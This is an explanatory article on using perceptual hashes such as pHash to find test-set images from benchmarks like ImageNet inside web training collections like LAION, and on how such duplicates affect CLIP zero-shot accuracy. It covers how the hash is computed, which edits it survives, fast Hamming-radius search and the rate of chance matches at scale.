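# Perceptual-hash checks for overlap between training data and vision benchmarks, and the effect of duplicates on zero-shot accuracy

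## Zero-shot scores and how test images get into web training data

Researchers train image-recognition models on one collection of pictures and score them on another, called a test set or benchmark. The score is informative only if the test pictures were absent from training. Many models are now trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures, and many benchmarks also contain web pictures, so the two collections can overlap. Researchers call this overlap contamination. One common way to look for it is to compute each picture's perceptual hash, a short string of bits that is equal or nearly equal for visually similar copies.

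### CLIP and zero-shot classification

Most work on this problem concerns CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a family of models from OpenAI, and its open imitations. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and text into vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length. Training runs in batches of N = 32,768 pairs. For each batch, the software computes the cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction, between every picture and every text, giving N² values. Training raises the N values for true pairs and lowers the other N² − N. It uses no list of categories, so the model learns only which text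 goes with which picture.

This is enough to build a classifier out of words. Suppose a test photograph shows a lighthouse and the permitted answers are lighthouse, teapot and dragonfly. The researcher writes "A photo of a lighthouse." and a matching sentence for each of the other two names. The text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and the image encoder does the same for the photograph. In this invented example, the cosine similarities between the photograph and the three sentences are 0.27, 0.22 and 0.18. CLIP multiplies them by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and converts the results into probabilities. At the cap, lighthouse gets just over 99%, but scoring uses only the ranking. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, write φ(x) for the vector of picture x and c_j for the text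 vector of class j, both scaled to length one. The prediction is the class j with the largest product φ(x)·c_j.

Zero-shot accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly without training on the benchmark's labelled examples. The best CLIP model in 2021 reached 76.2% on ImageNet, the standard benchmark for naming objects in photographs, compared with 11.5% for an earlier zero-shot system. Prompt wording also affects the score. Using the template "A photo of a" instead of bare class names added 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5. These gains are a useful comparison for any effect of contamination.

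The "zero" in zero-shot counts labelled examples from the benchmark. It carries no promise that the benchmark's pictures were missing from the 400 million.

### The training sets

OpenAI collected its image-text pairs by searching for text that contained one of 500,000 queries, keeping up to 20,000 pairs per query, and has never released them. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), most replications of CLIP use open collections, most often those of LAION, a group that builds public datasets. Outsiders can therefore search LAION's data for test images, but they have to rely on OpenAI's own account of its data.

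In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) extracted every image tag with alt-text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Alt-text is the description a browser shows when it cannot load an image. They downloaded the images, dropped very small files and very short texts, and used CLIP to remove pairs whose image and text had a cosine similarity below 0.3. About 413 million pairs remained. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) repeated the process on a larger scale and collected 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion are in the English subset, LAION-2B. LAION distributes a list of web addresses with captions and other metadata, so anyone who wants to hash the images must first download them.

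### The test sets

ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from WordNet, a database of English nouns and their synonyms. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how the dataset's makers entered the synonyms into image search engines and had crowd workers check the results. The official test labels are secret, so nearly everyone reports accuracy on the 50,000 validation images and treats them as the test set.

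Several newer test sets use ImageNet's class names with different images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built ImageNet-V2 by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could. ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), contains renditions such as paintings, toys, origami and tattoos. ImageNet-Sketch, from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), contains black-and-white drawings found by searching Google Images for "sketch of" and the class name. Classes that had too few drawings also contain flipped and rotated copies, so one drawing on the web can match several test images. ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but it includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch for those classes, so a single leaked drawing can affect both benchmarks.

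Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A, described in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, by keeping only photographs that a standard classifier got wrong. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs and ended with 80. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds, instead of collecting images from the web.

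CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are older sets of 32-by-32-pixel pictures. MS-COCO and Flickr30K pair photographs with human-written captions. They are used to test CLIP-style models on a different task, retrieval, in which the model ranks the pictures for a given caption. The usual score is the share of captions for which the right picture ranks in the top five.

| Test set | Pictures | Classes | Where the pictures came from |
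|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 1,000 | Almost entirely Flickr |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Flickr, 2012 to 2014 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Mainly Flickr, plus some drawings from ImageNet-Sketch |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | Google image search |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | iNaturalist, Flickr, DuckDuckGo and other sites |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 313, of which 113 are also in ImageNet | New photographs by crowd workers |
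| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 10,000 each | 10 and 100 | Tiny Images, a 2007 collection from search engines |
| MS-COCO | About 330,000 in the whole collection | None (captions) | Flickr |
| Flickr30K | About 31,000 in the whole collection | None (captions) | Flickr |

### How test pictures reach the training data

Flickr, the photo-sharing site, appears in most rows of that table, and a shared source is the most obvious way for test images to get into training data. In one documented case, Radford and colleagues trained CLIP partly on a filtered subset of YFCC100M, a collection of about 100 million Flickr items. Country211, a benchmark for identifying the country where a photograph was taken, also draws on YFCC100M, and of the 35 datasets they checked, it had the largest overlap with the training data. Shared search terms may also cause overlap, though less visibly, because two teams that search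 the web for the same words will sometimes find the same pictures. OpenAI's query list included the WordNet entries, and the ImageNet team had searched with WordNet synonyms a decade earlier.

Dataset builders who worry about overlap tend to restrict images by date. For its Flickr training set, *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) searched only the five years from July 2014, long after ImageNet was built, to keep out ImageNet's validation images. Recht and colleagues likewise limited ImageNet-V2 to photographs from after ImageNet's 2012 release, partly because near-copies of the older images would have been hard to detect. A date limit works on a site with reliable upload dates, but not for a general crawl, which collects both old and new pages.

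Photographs also get copied from one website to another. LAION's procedure accepts any image tag with alt-text, wherever the photograph first appeared. If a travel blog copies a lighthouse photograph from Flickr, shrinks it and writes new alt-text, the blog's version becomes a separate candidate. The duplicate filter for LAION-400M compared only web addresses and alt-text, so it would not stop both versions from getting in. This is an inference from how the pipeline works, and the LAION papers do not report how often it happens to benchmark photographs.

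The remaining route is publication of the benchmark itself. Research groups put test sets online for download, and pictures then spread to papers, tutorials and dataset viewers, where a crawler can collect them. To guard against this, Barbu and colleagues put a thin red border around every ObjectNet picture, and users remove it just before testing. The terms on Hugging Face's *ObjectNet (720P Shortest Edge)* page require anyone who reposts a picture to keep the border, so that people who assemble training sets can recognise it. Barbu and colleagues had in mind an earlier case of overlap, in which other researchers found pictures common to ImageNet and Caltech-UCSD Birds, a popular benchmark of bird species.

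ObjectNet shows why it helps to consider the routes separately. Schuhmann and colleagues argue in the LAION-5B paper that ObjectNet is probably absent from their data because its pictures did not come from the web. That rules out a shared source, but the pictures could still have entered the data through publication, since ObjectNet had been available online since 2019 and LAION's collections appeared in 2021 and 2022. The case for ObjectNet's absence is stronger for OpenAI's data because, according to Radford and colleagues, the ObjectNet photographs are newer than the training set.

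### What counts as a copy

An exact duplicate is a copy of an image with every pixel unchanged. Recht and colleagues found one in Tiny Images for every image in CIFAR-10, as expected, since CIFAR-10 is a subset of Tiny Images. On the open web, exact duplicates are easier to detect than copies that a site has resized or recompressed, because resizing and recompression change the pixels.

A near-duplicate is a copy of a picture that has been resized, compressed, cropped, recoloured or overlaid with text. The blog's lighthouse is one. Definitions vary a little between papers, and the differences affect the counts. When Recht and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 test and training sets, they counted two pictures as near-duplicates if they showed the same object in the same pose, allowing for differences in zoom, colour, stretch and small shifts of position. By that standard, about 800 of the 10,000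 test pictures had a near-duplicate in the training set. Two photographs taken a moment apart would also count, although neither is a copy of the other.

Different pictures of the same thing, such as two tourists' photographs of one lighthouse, are not duplicates, and a model that learns from one to recognise the other is working as intended. But the boundary can be unclear. Recht and colleagues' Flickr searches for the class "horizontal bar" returned a series of similar pictures of the same scenes at the 2012 Olympics, and they removed the surplus as near-duplicates. A stricter definition of a duplicate would treat those photographs as distinct. An overlap check that compares what pictures show will also draw the line in a different place from one that compares their layout of light and dark.

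### Why a leak would matter

Accuracy on a test set of, say, 50,000 Flickr photographs is an estimate of accuracy on all the photographs that a model might be given later. The estimate is valid only if the model is independent of the sample. In the worst case that Radford and colleagues describe, a complete copy of a benchmark leaks into the training data and the score no longer tests generalisation. A model could then score highly by recalling pictures, yet fail on new ones. Recht and colleagues note that models usually do very well on their training data, so a test picture that nearly duplicates a training picture tests memorisation more than generalisation.

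Large models also train on the same images many times, which gives them more opportunity to memorise them. Radford and colleagues trained on their 400 million pairs for 32 passes. Cherti and colleagues' longest runs on LAION-2B processed 34 billion samples, which is roughly 15 passes.

Test images in the training data can also distort comparisons between models. Schuhmann and colleagues report that CLIP models with the same small architecture scored nearly the same on ImageNet, with 63.3% when trained on OpenAI's data and 62.9% when trained on LAION-400M. On ImageNet-Sketch, the LAION model led by 49.4% to 42.3%. LAION-400M may simply contain more drawings, or it may contain the test drawings, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

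Schuhmann and colleagues did not regard overlap as a serious threat to their results, mainly because OpenAI had looked for it in its own data and found few cases where it made a substantial difference. That finding is only suggestive about LAION's data, and they left measuring overlap in LAION-5B to future work. Cherti and colleagues later ran a simple hash check against the LAION data and reported little or no overlap.

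Developers could instead remove every test image before training. But Radford and colleagues point out that developers would then have to know in advance every benchmark that anyone might later use, and a new benchmark would mean either expensive retraining or an unmeasured risk of overlap. So researchers mostly search for duplicates after training, to find out how many test images have a copy in the training data and whether those copies raise the score. Finding many copies doesn't show that the score is inflated, because CLIP learns from captions, and the caption next to a leaked image may have nothing to do with the benchmark's label.

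Comparing each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with each of the 413 million images in LAION-400M takes about 20 trillion comparisons. That is impractical at full resolution, so perceptual-hash checks first shrink each image to a few dozen bits.

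## How a perceptual hash is computed and which changes it survives

A cryptographic hash function such as MD5 or SHA-1 turns a file of any length into a short string with a fixed number of bits. Identical files always give identical strings, so these functions can find exact duplicates. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, used one to remove repeated files from a million Flickr photographs before their experiments. Cryptographic hashes don't work for finding altered copies because, as Venkatesan, Koon and colleagues (2000) point out in *Robust Image Hashing*, changing even one bit of the input changes the output dramatically. If the travel blog alters a single pixel of its lighthouse photograph, the new hash will not resemble the old one.

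A perceptual hash has to tolerate changes to a picture and still tell different pictures apart. In *Implementation and Benchmarking of Perceptual Image Hash Functions*, Zauner (2010) notes that these aims conflict. A hash that tolerates more kinds of editing also misses more of the differences between pictures, and most of the method's strengths and failures follow from this tradeoff.

### The steps of pHash

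pHash is one of the most popular perceptual hashes and the easiest to obtain. Its first steps discard nearly everything in the picture. The software converts the photograph to greyscale, since most of the visible content lies in the brightness, and then shrinks it to a grid of 32 by 32 cells without preserving its proportions. If the lighthouse photograph measures 1,024 by 768 pixels, each cell stands for a patch of 768 pixels. The whole picture is now 1,024 numbers.

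The next step is a discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns. For a grid with N rows and columns, where x(i,j) is the brightness of the cell in row i and column j, the coefficient for each pattern is

X(u,v) = (2/N) · Σᵢ Σⱼ x(i,j) · cos[(2i+1)uπ/2N] · cos[(2j+1)vπ/2N]

with i and j running from 0 to N − 1. Here u is the number of half-waves from top to bottom and v the number from left to right. The coefficient X(0,0) is proportional to the average brightness. For X(0,1), the cosine weights fall from nearly +1 at the left edge to nearly −1 at the right, so this coefficient is large and positive if the left side is brighter than the right. Coefficients with high u and v measure fine texture, where brightness alternates from one cell to the next.

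Suppose a row of four cells has brightness values of 200, 180, 60 and 40. The weights for one half-wave are 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, and the one-dimensional version of the formula, with a factor of √(2/4) in front, gives a coefficient of about 137. Reversing the row changes the coefficient to about −137.

pHash keeps only 64 of the 1,024 coefficients, those with the lowest frequencies. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, who used pHash to remove duplicates from a new training set of 104 million pictures, take the 8-by-8 block in the top-left corner of the grid, where u and v run from 0 to 7. The original pHash library differs slightly. According to Zauner, it blurs the picture before shrinking it, and it takes u and v from 1 to 8, which leaves out the average brightness and every pattern that varies in only one direction. Hashes from the two versions are not interchangeable,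 so a researcher has to process the test set and the training set with the same software.

The software then finds the median of the 64 coefficients. It writes a 1 for each coefficient above the median and a 0 for each one below, which gives a 64-bit string. To compare two pictures, it counts the positions where their strings differ, a number called the Hamming distance. Two unrelated pictures should differ in about 32 positions, because each bit has about an even chance of differing.

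### An example with eight coefficients

An invented case with eight coefficients instead of 64 shows what happens when someone saves a picture again at lower quality.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coefficient | 41 | −12 | 7 | 3 | −5 | 18 | −20 | 1 |
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After recompression | 40 | −11 | 8 | 1.5 | −5 | 19 | −19 | 2.5 |
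| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the original picture, the two middle values are 1 and 3, so the median is 2 and the hash is 10110100. After recompression, they are 1.5 and 2.5, so the median is still 2, but the hash is now 10100101. The two hashes differ in the fourth and eighth positions, a Hamming distance of 2.

Seven of the eight coefficients changed, but only two bits did. The fourth and eighth coefficients began one unit from the median, and each moved by 1.5 and crossed it. The next closest coefficient, at 7, is five units from the median, so a shift of 1.5 could not have changed its bit. Because the hash records only which side of the median a coefficient falls on, small errors don't change the bits for most coefficients in an ordinary photograph.

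The two bits flipped together because a median threshold always produces equal numbers of 1s and 0s, as Coskun, Sankur and Memon note in *Spatio–Temporal Transform Based Video Hashing* (2006). If one coefficient drops below the median, another has to rise above it, so the distance between two such hashes is even unless several coefficients in a picture tie at the median. This fits McKeown and Buchanan's published measurements for pHash, in which every reported median and extreme corresponds to an even number of bits.

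### Origins and related hashes

The 2000 paper by Venkatesan and colleagues, which Aubin and colleagues credit for pHash, describes a different algorithm. It breaks the image into wavelets (short wave patterns, each confined to one region of the picture), cuts the result into random rectangles and computes statistics for each. An error-correcting code then absorbs small differences, so two copies should produce exactly the same string. A secret key controls the randomness to guard against adversaries who might forge a picture to match a given hash. In tests on about 100 images, the final hash survived rotations of up to 2 degrees and crops of up to 10% of the area.

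pHash has no key, and anyone can work out how to defeat it. This matters to a platform that blocks illegal images, but much less to a benchmark check, since a blogger who reposts a lighthouse is not trying to hide it from researchers.

The closer ancestor is a hash for video. According to Zauner, the programmers of the pHash library were inspired by a 2004 paper by Coskun and Sankur. Their 2006 paper with Memon describes the technique in full. It shrinks a clip to 64 frames of 32 by 32 pixels, applies a three-dimensional cosine transform, with time as the third dimension, selects 64 low-frequency coefficients and compares each with the median. Coskun and colleagues left out the lowest frequencies because those frequencies help little in telling clips apart. Including them reduced the average distance between different clips from 32.01 bits to 31.34. The pHash library applies the same method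 to still pictures. It reached version 0.9.0 in March 2010, according to the project's page, *What is a perceptual hash?*. Zauner's thesis described and tested it that July.

Simpler hashes skip the cosine transform. Average hash shrinks the picture and sets each bit by whether a cell is brighter than the average of all cells. Difference hash sets each bit by whether a cell is brighter than the one to its right. The programming notes *Perceptual Hash (phash)* describe average hash as the easiest and fastest, but a little inaccurate and prone to false matches. Blockhash is similar to average hash but longer, with 256 bits, each set from the mean brightness of a block.

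Meta's PDQ is an improved pHash for matching pictures at the scale of a social network. Like pHash, it uses a cosine transform, but it shrinks the picture more carefully and produces a longer hash of 256 bits. With more bits, the share that differs between unrelated pictures varies less, so accidental near-matches are rarer. McKeown and Buchanan measured this share among random pairs of Flickr photographs and found a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points for PDQ and 6.5 for pHash.

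### Measured robustness

McKeown and Buchanan ran the largest of these comparisons. They made seven altered versions of each of 250,000 Flickr photographs and measured how much each version's hash differed from the original's. As a baseline, they compared each photograph in the full set of one million with 50 random others, for about 50 million pairs. The table gives the average percentage of bits that differed, and the last column shows how often pHash produced the same hash for the altered copy and the original.

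| Alteration | pHash, 64 bits | PDQ, 256 bits | Blockhash, 256 bits | Identical pHash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement to 150% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.1% | 94.0% |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 83.9% |
| Windows thumbnail, 96 pixels | 2.5% | 7.2% | 2.5% | 39.1% |
| Watermark in one corner | 12.3% | 10.3% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Crop of 5% from every side | 16.9% | 32.6% | 16.7% | 0.04% |
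| Black border, 30 pixels | 26.6% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 0% |
| Mirror image | 49.0% | 49.8% | 44.5% | 0% |
| Unrelated picture | 49.0% | 50.0% | 49.2% | – |

For pHash, 1% is about two thirds of a bit. A search for identical hashes would therefore find nearly all the enlarged copies but miss most of the thumbnails. Allowing a distance of 2 bits would find at least half of the thumbnails, because their median distance was 2.

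Crops are harder to recover by loosening the limit, because a limit loose enough to catch a typical crop would also let in unrelated pictures. The average cropped copy is 11 bits from its original, while the closest of the 50 million random pairs were only 6 bits apart. PDQ separates crops from unrelated pictures about as well, since the average cropped copy lies about five standard deviations below the mean distance between unrelated pairs for both hashes. Cropping changes a much larger share of PDQ's bits, 33% on average, but its unrelated pairs also cluster more tightly around 50%.

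Some hashes change much more than average. JPEG compression alone changed 30 of the 64 bits in at least one photograph's hash. Judging from the algorithm, this could happen in a nearly featureless picture, where many coefficients lie close to the median and small compression errors can push them across it.

Zauner's earlier tests used only 45 pictures but included rotation. Rotating the pictures by 5 degrees changed 34% of pHash's bits on average, or about 21 of 64. Compressing them at quality 80 changed almost none. Resizing changed more bits than in the later study. Shrinking large photographs to a width of 1,024 pixels changed 7.6% of bits on average and 22% in the worst case. The two studies used different software. The library Zauner tested blurs the picture over a fixed 7-by-7 square of pixels before shrinking it. That square covers a larger share of a small copy than of a large original,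 which may explain some of the gap.

### Resizing, compression and brightness

Resizing a picture changes its hash little because pHash resizes every picture to a 32-by-32 grid. A large lighthouse photograph and a smaller copy on a blog produce grids with nearly the same values. Even a stretched copy should match, since the software ignores proportions. CIFAR's test pictures are already 32 by 32 pixels, so a full-size original on the web could in principle get nearly the same hash as its CIFAR version.

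pHash tends to survive JPEG compression. Like pHash, JPEG applies a cosine transform, but to small blocks of the picture, and it saves space mainly by storing fine detail coarsely, which pHash never uses. Errors in individual pixels also tend to cancel when pHash merges hundreds of pixels into a single cell.

Changing the brightness by adding the same amount to every cell alters only X(0,0), which is normally so far above the median that its bit stays the same. Changing the contrast by multiplying every cell by the same factor scales the coefficients and the median together, so no bit changes. Colour edits that leave the greyscale values alone have no effect, but an edit that darkens the reds and lightens the blues can reverse which parts of the picture are brighter. This fits what Aubin and colleagues saw in their data, where pHash worked despite slight differences in colour grading but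 failed on larger colour shifts.

### Flips, crops and rotations

The clearest failure is on mirror images, and it follows from the cosine formula. In the four-cell row above, reversing the order turned 137 into −137. Similarly, in two dimensions, mirroring a picture from left to right reverses the sign of every coefficient with an odd v and leaves the others unchanged. Half of the 64 coefficients have an odd v. Because the median is usually close to zero, most of the coefficients that change sign also cross the median, so about 32 bits flip, which is about as many as differ between unrelated pictures.

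McKeown and Buchanan's data also support this explanation. If mirroring randomised the bits, the distances would vary as much as they do between unrelated pictures. Instead, their standard deviation is 3.4 percentage points, about half the 6.5 for unrelated pictures, which is what one would expect if nearly the same number of bits flips every time. Other hashes have the same problem. In *Rihamark*, Zauner, Steinebach and Hermann (2011) report that none of the four hashes they tested survived a horizontal flip.

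An overlap check can catch mirrored copies by hashing each test picture twice, once as it is and once mirrored, though this requires a second search. Without this step, a check would undercount overlap on ImageNet-Sketch, because pHash can match a leaked drawing to the unflipped test picture but miss the flipped copies in the same test set.

Crops and small rotations change the hash by moving the picture's content across the 32-cell grid. Removing 5% from each side shifts the content near the edges by about 1.6 cells, and rotating the picture by 5 degrees shifts it by about 1.4. Such shifts hardly change the coefficients of the broadest patterns, but the finest patterns in the 8-by-8 block have half-waves less than five cells long, so their coefficients can change considerably. PDQ keeps 256 coefficients, which include even finer patterns, and this probably explains why cropping changes a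 larger share of its bits. Adding a border shifts the content inwards and also introduces a strong pattern.

### Unrelated pictures with similar hashes

Aubin and colleagues show groups of pictures from their own data where the hash succeeds and where it fails. Pictures at distance 0 have identical hashes. In their examples, pictures at distance 2 are copies that look the same and differ only in compression or a few pixels. Those at distance 4 are still copies of one picture, with slightly different resolution or colour.

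But they also show unrelated pictures at a distance of 1. One group consists of horizontal stripe patterns. In another, a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug each appear as a small object on a uniform background. A third has a pill icon, a shoe and an SD card, each centred on white. These examples were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Still, no single limit separates copies from chance matches, because a limit of 4 accepts the bee and the mug as duplicates and a limit of 0 rejects genuine copies.

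The cause is plainest in a picture of perfectly horizontal stripes. Brightness never changes from left to right, so the 56 of the 64 coefficients with v of 1 or more are all zero. The median is then also zero, so all 56 tie with it and get the same bit. X(0,0) is always positive, which leaves only seven bits that can vary, so any two such pictures are within 7 bits of each other however different their stripes are. In the original library, which leaves out patterns that vary in only one direction, all 64 coefficients would be zero and every such picture would have the same hash. Ties like these would also explain how Aubin and colleagues found a distance of 1, an odd number.

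When a picture shows a small object on a plain background, shrinking the picture reduces the object to a patch a few cells wide. The low-frequency coefficients record the patch's position and rough size, but little about whether it is a bee or a mug, so pictures of different objects can get similar hashes. The same can happen with drawings on white paper, so a match for an ImageNet-Sketch picture needs a closer check than a match for a detailed photograph.

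Shared layout has a milder version of the same effect. When McKeown and Buchanan added the same black border to unrelated photographs, the average pHash distance between them fell from 31 bits to 27. A shared watermark lowered it only to 30, but at least one randomly chosen pair of watermarked pictures had identical hashes. Pictures from a single shop or stock-photo agency often share a frame or logo. Such coincidences become more frequent as the number of comparisons grows, so they are a serious problem in a collection the size of LAION's.

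Aubin and colleagues used pHash as a first pass on their own training set. Together with a check for repeated web addresses, it removed about 19.7 million duplicates within individual sources and 1.94 million more between sources. A neural network trained to detect copies then removed another 5.22 million, many of them flipped, cropped, recoloured or watermarked copies that pHash had missed.

### Scanned documents

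pHash works better on photographs of objects than on pages of text. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Models tested on it sort the pages into 16 types, such as letter, invoice and résumé. Larson and Leach looked for second scans of the same page and for what they call template matches, such as the same order form filled in for two different purchases.

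Larson and Leach argue that perceptual hashing would miss both repeat scans of a page and forms completed from the same template. Two scans differ in noise and alignment, often by enough to change the hash, and two completed forms differ in their contents. Larson and Leach did not measure how many duplicates pHash would find, so the argument is untested. The claim about scans fits the evidence on rotation, since a page scanned slightly crooked is a rotated copy. The claim about forms is less certain, because typed words are fine detail, and most of it disappears when the page shrinks to 32 by 32 cells. Aubin and colleagues show two quotation images with the same portrait and different text that are only 4 bits apart, although two bar charts made from one template are 20 bits apart. pHash might well match forms, but it could not distinguish a second scan from a different order on the same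 form, or perhaps from another page with a similar block of text.

Larson and Leach used a slower method. For each test page, they took the ten training pages with the most similar CLIP vectors. They then compared the printed structure of the pages point by point, along with the text that a character-recognition program had read from them. On 1,472 pairs that they had judged by hand, the method found 83% of the true matches and reported no false ones. In the full benchmark, it found a duplicate or template match in the training set for 35.2% of the 40,000 test pages. The rate ranged from 2% for file folders to 82% for product specifications, where companies used the same printed forms for years.

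The audit also tested whether the repeated pages raise scores. Models trained on the benchmark were 1.8 to 4.2 percentage points less accurate on the pages without a detected match than on the full test set. For zero-shot models that classify the page image, which had never trained on the benchmark, accuracy changed by −0.1 to +1.4 points. The pages without a detected match therefore do not seem to be harder, and the trained models probably benefited from the repetition.

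The 35.2% rate depends heavily on counting template matches. Larson and Leach include them because the task is to recognise a type of document, and training on one completed form already exposes a model to the layout that identifies the next. The narrower definition of a near-duplicate used for photographs would exclude two different orders on the same form, so the rate would be lower.

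## Searching hundreds of millions of hashes for test images

A 64-bit hash takes eight bytes, so the hashes of all 413 million pictures in LAION-400M fit into about 3.3 gigabytes, which a laptop can hold in memory. Most of the work is downloading and hashing the pictures. A researcher then has to decide whether to count only identical hashes as matches or also hashes that differ in a few bits.

### Exact lookup

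The search for identical hashes uses a hash table, which stores each entry at an address computed from the entry itself. The researcher puts all the training hashes into the table. For each test picture, the program computes the address from the picture's hash and checks whether the same hash is stored there. One lookup takes about the same time however many entries the table holds, so checking ImageNet's validation set takes 50,000 lookups instead of 20 trillion comparisons.

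Exact lookup misses every copy whose hash has changed by even one bit, so the number it misses depends on how websites alter images. Suppose that, of the web copies of a benchmark's images, 50% are recompressed, 30% are thumbnails, 10% are watermarked and 10% are cropped. At the rates McKeown and Buchanan measured for pHash, exact lookup would find 54% of these copies, nearly all of them recompressed images or thumbnails.

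A hash search can flag a higher share of leaked test images than of individual copies, because a test image with several copies in the training data needs only one of them to match. *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (Webster et al., 2023) estimates from compressed CLIP vectors that about 700 million images in that collection, roughly a third, are duplicates. If a test image has three copies and each has an independent 54% chance of keeping its hash, the chance that at least one matches is 90%. The true figure would be lower, because websites copy images from one another, including any alterations.

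Differences in software can also hide a match. *Dataset Collections* (2026), an audit of repeated scans in public collections of 3D medical images, notes that the hash depends on how the software loads a file, including format conversion, orientation and resampling. Exact lookup is the most sensitive to these differences. If a researcher resamples the test pictures differently from the training pictures, the distance between two copies could rise from 0 to 2, and the lookup would miss the match.

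### Search within a radius

To find hashes up to r bits away, a program could generate every string within that distance of the test hash and look each one up. For 64-bit hashes, the number of strings is

L(r) = C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,r)

where C(64,z) is the number of ways to choose z positions out of 64. This comes to 65 strings for a radius of 1, 679,121 for a radius of 4 and about 704 million for a radius of 7. LAION-400M has fewer pictures than that, so at radius 7 it would be quicker to compare the test hash with every training hash in turn.

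*Fast Exact Search in Hamming Space with Multi-Index Hashing* (Norouzi, Punjani and Fleet, 2013) describes a faster method, which splits each hash into blocks. The invented 8-bit hashes from the recompression example, 10110100 and 10100101, differ in the fourth and eighth positions. Split into three blocks, they become 101-101-00 and 101-001-01. Two differing bits can affect at most two blocks, so at least one block must match exactly, and here the first one does. In general, if two hashes differ in at most r positions and are split the same way into r + 1 blocks, at least one block matches exactly.

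The program therefore keeps a separate table for each block position. It looks up each block of the test hash in the matching table and collects every training hash that shares a block. It then computes the full Hamming distance for these candidates and discards those further away than r. The shortcut does not reduce recall, because every hash within the radius is among the candidates.

At radius 4, a 64-bit hash splits into four blocks of 13 bits and one of 12. This takes five lookups, but a 13-bit block has only 8,192 possible values, so many unrelated hashes share the same value. With 400 million random hashes, the five lookups return about 293,000 candidates per test image. *Learning Hash Codes via Hamming Distance Targets* (2018) recommends r + 1 blocks for most practical cases. Norouzi and colleagues prefer fewer, longer blocks, with a search over a small radius within each.

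Their version suits a collection of this size better. With two blocks of 32 bits, hashes that differ in at most 4 positions must differ in at most 2 positions in the first half or at most 1 in the second. The program makes 529 lookups in the first table and 33 in the second, which should return about 52 candidates in total. Norouzi and colleagues found that a lookup and a candidate check take about the same time, so the longer blocks make the search several hundred times faster here. Their rule of thumb is to set the block length to the base-2 logarithm of the number of hashes, which is about 29 bits for 400 million.

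### Chance matches and the size of the corpus

A larger radius finds more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures. If every bit of every hash were an independent coin flip, a test picture would match any one training picture with probability L(r)/2⁶⁴. Multiplying by the number of training pictures gives the average number of chance matches per test picture.

| Radius | 1 million training pictures | 400 million | 5.85 billion (LAION-5B) |
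|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00000004 | 0.000015 | 0.0002 |
| 6 | 0.000005 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.11 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 4 | 58 |

At a radius of 10 bits, a search of 1 million pictures gives about one chance match for every 100 test pictures. A search of 400 million gives about four for every test picture, so it would flag nearly the whole benchmark. To stay below one chance match per 100 test pictures, a researcher would have to cut the radius to 6 for a collection the size of LAION-400M and to 5 for LAION-5B. The search would then miss most cropped copies, because they differ from their originals by 11 bits on average.

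These figures are too low for pHash, even on detailed photographs. The median rule gives nearly every hash exactly 32 ones, and only about a tenth of all 64-bit strings have that many. Because the hashes fall in this smaller set, the expected number of chance matches among 400 million pictures rises from 0.000015 to about 0.00005 at radius 4, and from 4 to about 9 at radius 10.

Pictures that share a layout have a much larger effect. The closest pair among McKeown and Buchanan's 50 million random pairs differed by 6 bits. If the hashes were random, the chance of finding any pair that close would be about 1 in 4,400. The two images may have been copies of the same picture, though, since McKeown and Buchanan had removed only identical files.

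*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-centre hardware, uses a 64-bit perceptual hash to group near-duplicates among 762,129 pictures. An earlier version of the procedure chained matches, so if A matched B and B matched C, all three went into one group. This put 76,558 product photographs with white backgrounds into a single group. Without chaining, the largest group has 943 pictures. An overlap check avoids chaining because it compares each test picture directly with the training pictures, but a test picture with a white background can still match any training picture in such a group whose hash is close to its own.

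The most extreme case comes from medical scans. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) ran a 64-bit difference hash with a radius of 5 on a collection of children's chest X-rays. The hash flagged 93% of the test images, although file and pixel comparisons had found no duplicates. Chest X-rays all have nearly the same layout of light and dark, so the hash distinguishes them poorly. On a benchmark of brain scans with 5,600 training images, the hash flagged 63% of the test images, while a stricter pixel comparison flagged 28.8%. If the hashes were random, searching 5,600 images at that radius would produce two or three matches by chance per billion test images.

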